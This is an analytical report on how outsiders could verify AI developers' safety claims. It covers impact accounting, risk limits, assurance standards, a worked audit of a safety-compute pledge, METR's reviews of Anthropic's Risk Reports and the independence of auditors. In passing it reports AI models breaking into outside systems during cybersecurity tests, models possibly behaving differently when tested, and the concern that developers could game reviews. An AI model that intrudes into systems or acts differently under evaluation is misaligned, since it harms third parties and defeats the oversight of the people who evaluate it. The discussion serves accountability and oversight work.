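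In July 2020 the project published environmental costs for 1,800 companies. *How To Measure a Company’s Real Impact* (Cohen and Serafeim, 2020) reported that these costs came to $2.3 billion for Lufthansa and $4.8 billion for American Airlines, enough to make both unprofitable. The project went on to value products, employment and supply chains, and by 2023 it had issued 23 reports, according to *‘Impact transparency’ is the tipping point for an impact economy* (Cohen, 2023). *Corporate Environmental Impact* (Freiberg, Park and colleagues, 2020) disclosed a conflict of interest, as Serafeim, one of its authors, held shares in two firms that used the method.

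Andrew King and Kenneth Pucker criticized the project in the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Heroic Accounting*, arguing that financial accountants mostly record prices that somebody has paid, whereas impact accountants have to estimate nearly all of theirs. Even carbon, the easiest case, has no agreed price. The Trump administration used $1 to $7 a tonne, the Obama administration $42, and the economists Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz $100. An airline that emits 20 million tonnes and earns $1 billion would still make a profit after a carbon cost of $140 million (at $7 a tonne) or $840 million (at $42), but would make a loss after a cost of $2 billion (at $100).

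The values assigned to products were even less reliable. The project assumed that basic goods such as water benefit people more than luxuries do, and it classed air travel as a luxury because airlines often serve holiday destinations. King and Pucker questioned this classification, pointing out that a job interview can move online more easily than a visit to grandparents.

Three supporters of the project, Robert Zochowski, Katie Panella and Ben Carpenter, replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They said they wanted experts and affected people to agree on a range of acceptable values, and that the accounts would show results separately for each group of stakeholders rather than as one total. This is a reasonable answer for carbon, where the range is wide but based on a large body of research, but it helps much less where no research can establish the range's upper and lower limits.

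In July 2022 the project spun off a non-profit, the International Foundation for Valuing Impacts, which merged into a larger network, the Capitals Coalition (2025), in November 2025. Serafeim now chairs the network's standards board, which issued a draft method for valuing waste in 2026. According to the Capitals Coalition's *Impact Value Standards Board*, its database holds values for more than 150 environmental and social impacts across 218 countries. An AI developer could use the board's method for water to value what its data centres consume. The board also covers workplace injuries, which, like water use, happen often enough for a company to count. The developer could not value a catastrophe that has never happened in the same way, because it would have no quantity to multiply the price by.

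### Benefits that pay for risk

When benefits and harms are both measured in dollars, a benefit can cancel a harm. A critic in Sustainable Brands gives the example of a company that pollutes a watershed and donates to the local fire department. The accounts may balance, but the people who relied on the water still can't drink it. For an AI developer, the benefits might be medical discoveries or the time savings in Anthropic's Public Benefit Report, and the harm might be an added risk of catastrophe.

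Consider three invented models, with a catastrophe valued at $10 trillion:

| Model | Benefits | Added risk | Expected loss | Net value | Within a limit of 1 in 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | +$4 billion | Yes |
| B | $50 billion | 4 in 1,000 | $40 billion | +$10 billion | No |
| C | $0.5 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | −$0.5 billion | Yes |

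A developer that only added up costs and benefits would prefer model B, which is forty times as dangerous as model A. It would also have an incentive to find more benefits, because every extra $10 billion would offset another 1 in 1,000 of risk. A fixed limit on risk rules out B however useful it is. The limit isn't enough by itself, because model C is within it and still not worth releasing. It makes sense to apply the limit first and add up costs and benefits only for the models that pass.

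The Impact Economy Foundation's *Impact-Weighted Accounts Framework (IWAF)*, which is separate from the Harvard project, similarly tells companies not to combine their impacts into a single number. They may offset violations of people's rights against benefits elsewhere only if they also show the two separately. Catastrophic risk looks more like a violation of rights than an ordinary cost, because most of the people exposed to it never agreed to it and may get little of the benefit.

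Netting risks against benefits has serious defenders. A risk is only worth taking for some benefit, and a society that refused every risk would forgo life-saving treatments. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against current regulation of AI for existential risks because it would obstruct extraordinary benefits. Setting a risk limit also involves an implicit valuation, since someone who chooses 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 has decided that the models in between are worth their danger, without having to say why.

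Economists' estimates of how much extinction risk is worth accepting for the benefits of advanced AI differ widely. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner assume that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year, and conclude that society should develop it only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28 per cent. Jones found in earlier work that much larger risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces deaths from other causes, because extra income matters less to people as they get richer, while extra years of life keep more of their value. A developer could therefore greatly raise the acceptable risk by forecasting more cures, and nobody could check the forecast before the release.

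The calculation should also subtract deadweight, the benefits that would have happened anyway. The lunch club in the SROI guide claimed nothing for serving nutritious meals, because the council would otherwise have hired another provider to serve them. Developers often argue that if they held back, a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model. If so, the rival would soon have delivered most of the benefits too, so a developer that uses this argument to discount the danger should also discount the benefits. If it releases a model three months before its rivals, it can claim about three months of the benefits.

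Another argument for keeping risks and benefits separate comes from *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a physics paper on the risks of particle colliders. Benefits may justify taking a risk, but not calling it negligible. If a report gives only the net figure, readers can't tell whether the developer is claiming that the risk is negligible or that the benefits justify it.

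Limits also have weaknesses. A hundred releases that each add a risk of 1 in 1,000 add up to nearly 10 per cent, so the limit has to cover all of a developer's models over a period, and ideally the whole industry. Nobody can measure whether a model's risk is above or below 1 in 1,000 either. A sum requires somebody to enter a number anyway, and a low guess makes the danger look negligible. The rules in *R-BED* instead keep a claim "Unresolved" until the evidence shows that the rate is within the limit, and an unresolved claim does not count as safe. Applied strictly to catastrophes, that rule might block every release. This may be one reason why developers' safety frameworks set their thresholds on things testers can observe, such as whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a weapon.

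### Ranking with rough values

Supporters of impact accounting fall back on the argument that a rough value can still show which of two options is better. Cohen likes to quote a line he attributes to Keynes: "It is better to be roughly right than precisely wrong." A contributor to the Stanford Social Innovation Review adds that investors can compare companies' emissions without agreeing on the price of carbon, since the same price would apply to every company.

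The argument works when the options share the unknown quantity. If two filters cost the same and one blocks twice as many dangerous requests of the same kind, it is the better buy whether a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion or $100 trillion. But the money value is unnecessary here, because the count of blocked requests gives the same ranking. A developer needs money values to compare unlike things, and then the ranking depends on the guess. Suppose it has $5 million for one of two projects. The first would prevent frauds worth $10 million, and the second would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The second project is worth far more than the first if the reduction is 1 in 10,000 ($100 million), but less if it is 1 in a million ($1 million).

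When a safeguard has never failed in testing, the rule of three gives a ceiling on its failure rate that depends only on the number of trials. A safeguard with no failures in 300 trials has a ceiling of 1 per cent, and one with none in 3,000 has a ceiling of 0.1 per cent. The second looks ten times as safe, although the only known difference is that it had more trials. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparisons based on such ceilings can be incoherent, and that their pessimism compounds when analysts combine several.

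Some rankings stay the same even when the estimates behind them are far off. Gan found that spending safety compute early, and taking it from customers, came within one percentage point of the best rule he tested, whether the initial chance of catastrophe was 75 or 25 per cent. If a catastrophe cost $1 trillion, the benefit would be $240 billion in the first case and $110 billion in the second, but the advice would be the same. Other inputs, such as how much a cut in research delays progress, change his answer about who should give up the compute. Gan doesn't put a money value on the catastrophe. He limits how much service customers may lose and then looks for the lowest risk within that limit.

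According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" where nobody can put a probability on a catastrophe, and he would have regulators look for the cheapest way to achieve it. A developer can follow this advice with the figures it already has. It can compare safeguards against the same threat by their cost and effectiveness, without putting a money value on the world.

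If a developer does publish a return on its safety spending, the most useful figure to publish beside it is the break-even point, which the SROI guide recommends. Spending $1 billion to prevent a $1 trillion loss breaks even if it lowers the probability of that loss by 0.1 percentage points. For someone who puts the probability at 1 per cent, the spending would have to remove a tenth of the risk. If the probability is only 0.01 per cent, the spending cannot pay for itself even by removing the risk entirely. An auditor could not determine which estimate is right, but could check the cost, the arithmetic, and whether the company used the same assumptions when it counted its benefits.

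## Testing the evidence inside a developer

An auditor checking what a developer spent on safety could ask the finance department whether a reported $1 billion is right, or she could trace the payments herself. Accountants offer two levels of assurance, which differ in how thoroughly the auditor checks. A reader who doesn't know which level the company bought can easily trust the auditor's signature too much.

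### Limited and reasonable assurance

A financial audit gives investors reasonable assurance, which means the practitioner gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low, though not zero. She gives a positive opinion, for example that a figure is fair in all material respects. Limited assurance takes less work and leaves more risk. The practitioner mostly questions managers and looks for inconsistent figures, and she concludes only that nothing has come to her attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong. Most companies that buy assurance on their sustainability reports choose the limited level.

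The newest international standard for such reports is ISSA 5000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issued in November 2024. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026 and covers both levels of assurance. Practitioners who are not accountants can also use it if they follow ethics and quality rules at least as demanding as those for accountants.

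Before accepting the work, the practitioner must establish that the criteria are suitable and that she can expect to get the evidence she needs. She then decides how large an error in each figure must be to matter, learns how the company produces its numbers, and works out where error or fraud is most likely. She must also judge whether information produced by the company is reliable enough to use. Limited assurance requires her to assess the risk of error in each disclosure as a whole, while reasonable assurance requires her to consider separately the different ways it could be wrong. For example, the reported work may not have taken place, or the company may have left something out or put it in the wrong category.

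It is debatable whether an AI developer's safety work counts as sustainability information. If it doesn't, the auditor can use ISAE 3000, the more general standard, and would work in much the same way.

### Auditing the 10 per cent pledge

Suppose a developer has adopted the draft commitment to use at least 10 per cent of its research compute for safety. At the end of the year it reports that 110,000 of its 1,000,000 research chip-hours, or 11 per cent, went to safety, and announces that it kept its commitment. It hires an auditor to give reasonable assurance on the 11 per cent figure.

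The auditor first decides how large an error must be to matter. If the company has overstated its safety work by more than 10,000 hours, it has missed its target, even though that is only one per cent of all research compute. She plans her tests to find errors smaller than 10,000 hours.

Next she checks the reported total of one million hours. A developer can raise its safety share by leaving other research out of the total, and a sample drawn from the reported hours would not reveal the omission. She therefore starts from records kept outside the research teams, such as cloud providers' invoices and the inventory of the company's own chips, and checks them against the report. In this case the totals agree, but 200,000 unreported hours of other research would have lowered the share from 11 to 9.2 per cent.

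She then works in the opposite direction, from the reported safety hours back to the job logs. Each log shows which chips ran and for how long, who started the job, and which project it was for. She finds a matching log for every hour in her sample, so she accepts that the work took place.

The auditor still has to find out whether the hours went to safety work, which under the draft depends on each project's main purpose. The largest project used 20,000 hours to train a model to follow long instructions more reliably. The company had registered it as safety research, arguing that a model that follows instructions is less likely to cause harm. But the auditor discovers that a product team had requested the project, that the researchers judged it by customers' coding tasks, and that the result went straight into the next release. She decides that its main purpose was commercial. She then draws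 180 of the other 90,000 hours at random and finds that 20 belong to projects with the same problem. From that rate of one in nine, she estimates that 10,000 of the 90,000 hours were also capability work.

| | Safety hours | Share of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's report | 110,000 | 11% |
| Without the instruction-following project | 90,000 | 9% |
| Without the estimated errors in other projects | 80,000 | 8% |

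The 30,000 hours of capability work no longer count towards the safety total, but they still count towards the million hours of research compute, because capability work is also research. The developer therefore used 8 per cent of its research compute for safety and missed its pledge.

The verdict here depends on the purpose of the instruction-following project, and two competent auditors might disagree about that, though they should agree about the invoices, the logs and the arithmetic. If the auditor counts the project as safety work, the estimate is 100,000 hours, or exactly 10 per cent, which would meet the developer's promise. But 20 mislabelled hours in a sample of 180 is consistent with about 6,000 to 14,000 mislabelled hours overall. Without the project, the share is between 7.6 and 8.4 per cent, clearly below what the developer promised. With it, the share is between 9.6 and 10.4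 per cent, and the auditor would need a bigger sample to reach a verdict. She should publish her decision about the project, and the number of hours that depended on it, beside the final percentage.

Her opinion also depends on how the developer responds. If it corrects the figure to 8 per cent, she can give a clean opinion, because the statement is accurate even though it shows that the developer broke its promise. If it insists on 11 per cent, she has to report that the figure is materially wrong.

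Under limited assurance, she might never have found the problem. She would have asked how staff classify projects, compared the 11 per cent with the budget and the previous year, and checked that the columns added up. If an answer had made her suspicious, the standard would have required her to do more work, but otherwise she could honestly have signed off.

METR, the evaluator that compared the companies' safety frameworks, came close to running a real version of this test in autumn 2026, during a longer study at Anthropic. The plan included a check of how the company divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. METR therefore did not confirm Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 per cent of its research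 and development compute in one week of July.

### Four levels of trust in the company

The auditor of the pledge assumed that the job logs were genuine. A company with skilled engineers could falsify its logs, and an outsider might not notice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that take this into account. Auditors at the higher levels have more access and rely less on the company's own statements.

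| Level | What the auditor can assess | Access | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Relies heavily on information from the company | Yes, as the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, more broadly | More non-public information, and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
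| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Deep enough to take fewer assumptions for granted | No |
| AAL-4 | The same range, and whether the company is deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Deep enough to rule out such deception | No |

The access could include model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues also list compute allocation, which an auditor of the 10 per cent pledge would need. At AAL-1 she might work from extracts the company had prepared. At AAL-2 she might search the logs herself and question the researchers. At AAL-4 she would have to rule out a second set of chips whose logs the company had not shown her.

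Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for advanced AI generally. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI developers, such as METR, and so have an interest in more auditing. But Brundage and colleagues concede that the two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally possible, so no auditor can currently rule out deception by a determined company.

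They also want audit findings to expire. Developers constantly change their models and the software around them, so a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. This matters little for the compute pledge, because the number of hours the company used last year is fixed. A conclusion that a model is safe would need conditions attached, and would lapse when the company changed the model or its safeguards in a way that violated those conditions.

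### Following a procedure and being safe

An auditor can also check a whole safety framework instead of a single figure. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) examines how an outsider could assess whether a company is following its own framework. It divides the design of a review into six questions: who conducts it, what information the reviewer considers, how they assess compliance, what the public learns, how the findings affect development and release, and when the review takes place. For each question, it offers a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach.

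Since these are separate choices, a company could open all its records to the reviewer but publish only a sentence about her findings. That would give the board good assurance but the public very little. Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, but they acknowledge that reviews cost money, can damage a company's reputation and risk leaking secrets. They think practices from other industries can reduce these problems.

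Checking whether a company followed its safety framework is a narrower task than checking whether its models are safe. A framework might require the company to test each new model for dangerous biological knowledge, write up the results and get a named officer's approval before release. If a reviewer finds the test records, the write-up and an approval dated before release, the company complied, even if the test was too easy to reveal a dangerous model. If the officer approved a harmless model a day after its release, the company broke its framework, although it endangered nobody.

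Anyone judging whether a model is safe has to decide whether the tests were good enough and whether the company looked for the right dangers. Anthropic makes its own case on both points in its Risk Reports, parts of which METR has reviewed.

### Anthropic's Risk Report and its reviewers

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which is 186 pages long, on 14 August 2026. It covers the company's models up to 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models' abilities.

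Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating on misalignment with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that is, to be able to do much harm unnoticed. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour across many situations. Two more concern whether Anthropic's precautions would limit the harm if the company is wrong. Logs cannot confirm claims like these. An auditor can check the experiments behind them but then has to judge how far the experiments support the claims, which is harder because models may behave differently when tested.

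In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thinks the risk rating of "low" is about right but doesn't accept Anthropic's argument for it. Anthropic breaks each risk down into the chance that a form of misalignment exists, the harm it would do and the share of that harm that precautions would fail to stop. Mowshowitz agrees that multiplying the three gives the risk by definition, but he doesn't see how anyone could measure them. He also rejects Anthropic's claim that its list of eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe is sufficient, because the next failure may not be on the list. He praises Anthropic for disclosing mistakes it could have kept to itself.

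The report includes a review of its argument by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is not independent, however good its criticisms are. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review but had not done so when the report came out.

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports for about a year by then. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two earlier models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR concluded that outside verification would become more important, but that its methods at the time would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

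In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of one section of Anthropic's February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, and METR found that Anthropic had made the basic error of counting a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the model's record since release supported it.

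An auditor could describe this result as a true statement with inadequate support. A company that reaches the right answer from weak evidence may not notice if the answer has changed by the next report. METR published its original review beside an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers can see what the criticism achieved. But METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not considered whether the company was right to leave that evidence out.

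Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only the report can judge whether its argument is coherent and whether the evidence, as Anthropic describes it, supports the rating, but they can't check whether that description is accurate. Similarly, if an auditor of the compute pledge had read the company's definitions and its total of 110,000 hours but no logs, she might have objected to a definition but would not have found the mislabelled project.

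Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the October review or to redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing. They also say that they made minor changes in response to the company's comments but changed none of their conclusions. An unused veto is still a serious weakness, because a reviewer who knows the company can suppress her work has a reason to soften it. METR's criticism of the February report is some evidence that METR did not soften its work. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future work.

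### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much better access for its next assessment. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, because a developer whose models help build their successors could soon move faster than anyone can check.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received from Anthropic, including measures of training, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with relevant staff. There were about fifteen interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions.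 It worked from records and conversations, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how quickly the index scores of Anthropic's models rose in each period.

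| Basis of the estimate | Current pace, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval understates how wrong the estimate could be, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about task difficulty, which alone can move the result from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later gain, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks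 less than its rivals do.

METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It presented its estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up as highly uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the chips to run it.

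These qualifications tend to get lost when others report the result. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives it as "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without the range or the restriction to well-specified tasks.

Inside access was useful because it let METR compare Anthropic's public claims with its private ones. In the public version of the August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early-warning threshold. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators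 in the private report.

A financial auditor would recognise the problem. The public sentence may have been accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to its own threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A review like Jurkovic and colleagues', or a reading of the public report, would probably not settle such a question without the underlying figures.

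In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered what this meant for the Risk Report. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. These views are consistent because such a threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger view from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold by the time of the November assessment. A compliance reviewer would have to investigate the crossing even if she were certain that the models were harmless.

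### Relying on METR's judgement

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. A table in the assessment lists the kinds of evidence that METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress.

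Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the information was commercially sensitive. Helping rivals is a real safety concern, because publishing methods for faster AI research would speed up every developer. But withholding them also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell whether a particular redaction was needed for safety or for commercial reasons.

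The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Anyone with the index scores can repeat the calculation that gave 1.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for anyone deciding how urgently to act, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. For this finding, readers have to trust that METR saw good evidence and interpreted it correctly, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

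Readers also have to trust METR's independence. Anthropic did not pay METR for the assessment but gave it free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR deserves credit for these disclosures, which let readers allow for possible bias but not judge how large it is.

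The hardest thing to verify is that Anthropic gave METR complete records. A company can leave records out without intending to mislead anyone. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems, and disclosed them in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The episode shows why an auditor of the compute pledge should begin with the invoices rather than the company's list of projects.

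The public doesn't see a financial auditor's working papers either. Investors accept this partly because the criteria are settled and a regulator can inspect the papers. METR's readers have neither protection. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full, unredacted audit report to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary to the public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the whole assessment and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it.

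Other developers have also given METR inside access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that build them. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The terms therefore vary widely between assessments, and a reader has to check them each time.

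In October 2026, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement, in which six METR employees now work in its offices as embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and can use internal tools, but that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A second auditor with the same job logs could repeat the test of the compute pledge and challenge the 8 per cent figure, but she could not challenge METR's overall estimate in the same way without the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

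## Choosing and paying the auditor

In most audits, the company chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor wants to be hired again, which gives her a reason to be lenient. Professional standards and the fear of losing her licence discourage leniency, but it is hard to tell how well, because outsiders seldom learn what an honest audit would have found. A trial in India measured both what auditors reported and what they should have reported.

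### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, samples the air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off anyone who files false reports. Despite these rules, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a factory could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Doing the work properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

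With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants, chosen at random, under the old system and changed four things for the other 233. They picked each plant's auditor by lottery and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. They also sent engineers from independent colleges to do unannounced "back-checks", repeating a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

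Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also checked the auditors' readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for particulates, the fine dust from their boilers, but the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors had reported readings just inside the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, at 73 per cent of the plants. The engineers found readings in that range at only 19 per cent. A figure just inside the limit was probably convenient to invent. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

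The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, but auditors still placed 39 per cent of plants just inside the particulate limit when the true share was 14 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system than in the comparison group, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. For one common measure of organic waste, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits rose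 by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the difference in average pollution, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test each one alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, but this comparison over time was not part of the randomised design. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. If a central fund paid the auditors but the plants still chose them, plants would look for a lenient one. If back-checks were the only change, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business. Assigning auditors by lottery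 would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

An accuracy bonus works only if a second person can repeat the auditor's measurement. That would be possible for the 10 per cent compute pledge but not for METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, where a bonus would only reward METR for agreeing with another expert.

### Certificates for factories

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. Barred windows and locked exits trapped many of them. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had relied on a local subcontractor's inspection to certify the factory under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. Pakistani investigators later concluded that extortionists had started the fire, and a court convicted two men in 2020. But the arson doesn't excuse the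 certification, because a factory needs usable exits however a fire starts.

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when one of them had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, or when the team was all male.

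The researchers had no back-checks, so they could not compare the reports with the true number of violations. Factories that pay for their own audits may also differ from those whose customers pay. The lottery in Gujarat rules out such differences as an explanation, and its results point in the same direction.

The finding about repeat visits is awkward for AI developers, because an embedded evaluator becomes more useful as she gets to know the company. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that embedding evaluators borrows from the use of resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs those inspectors itself and generally moves them to another site within seven years. AI evaluators could rotate too, but each replacement would need time to learn the company's systems and would be one more person who knows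 its secrets.

### The evaluators that AI developers have chosen

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty's staff will try to provoke harmful behaviour from models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can also check whether it is keeping its safety commitments.

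Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but says it will pay for the work directly because neither source exists yet. The evaluator, Accenture, is also Anthropic's customer, and Stanciuc adds that no company has a larger deployment of Claude Code.

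A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that an evaluator should not hold the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may pass the financial part of that test. Its revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even if it received Anthropic's whole $1 billion, spread over five years, that would be about 0.3 per cent of its income. But a client that is a small part of a firm's business can still matter a great deal to the people who serve it. In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million for auditing and consulting, which was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who handled the account in Houston depended on it heavily. The equivalent question here is how much of Faculty's income, and its managers' bonuses, will depend on Anthropic. Operational dependence is harder to dismiss if thousands of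 Accenture's programmers use Claude Code every day.

METR, which has had six employees working inside Anthropic since October, will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit specialising in biological risks, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators makes Anthropic less dependent on any one's judgement, although it still chooses them all.

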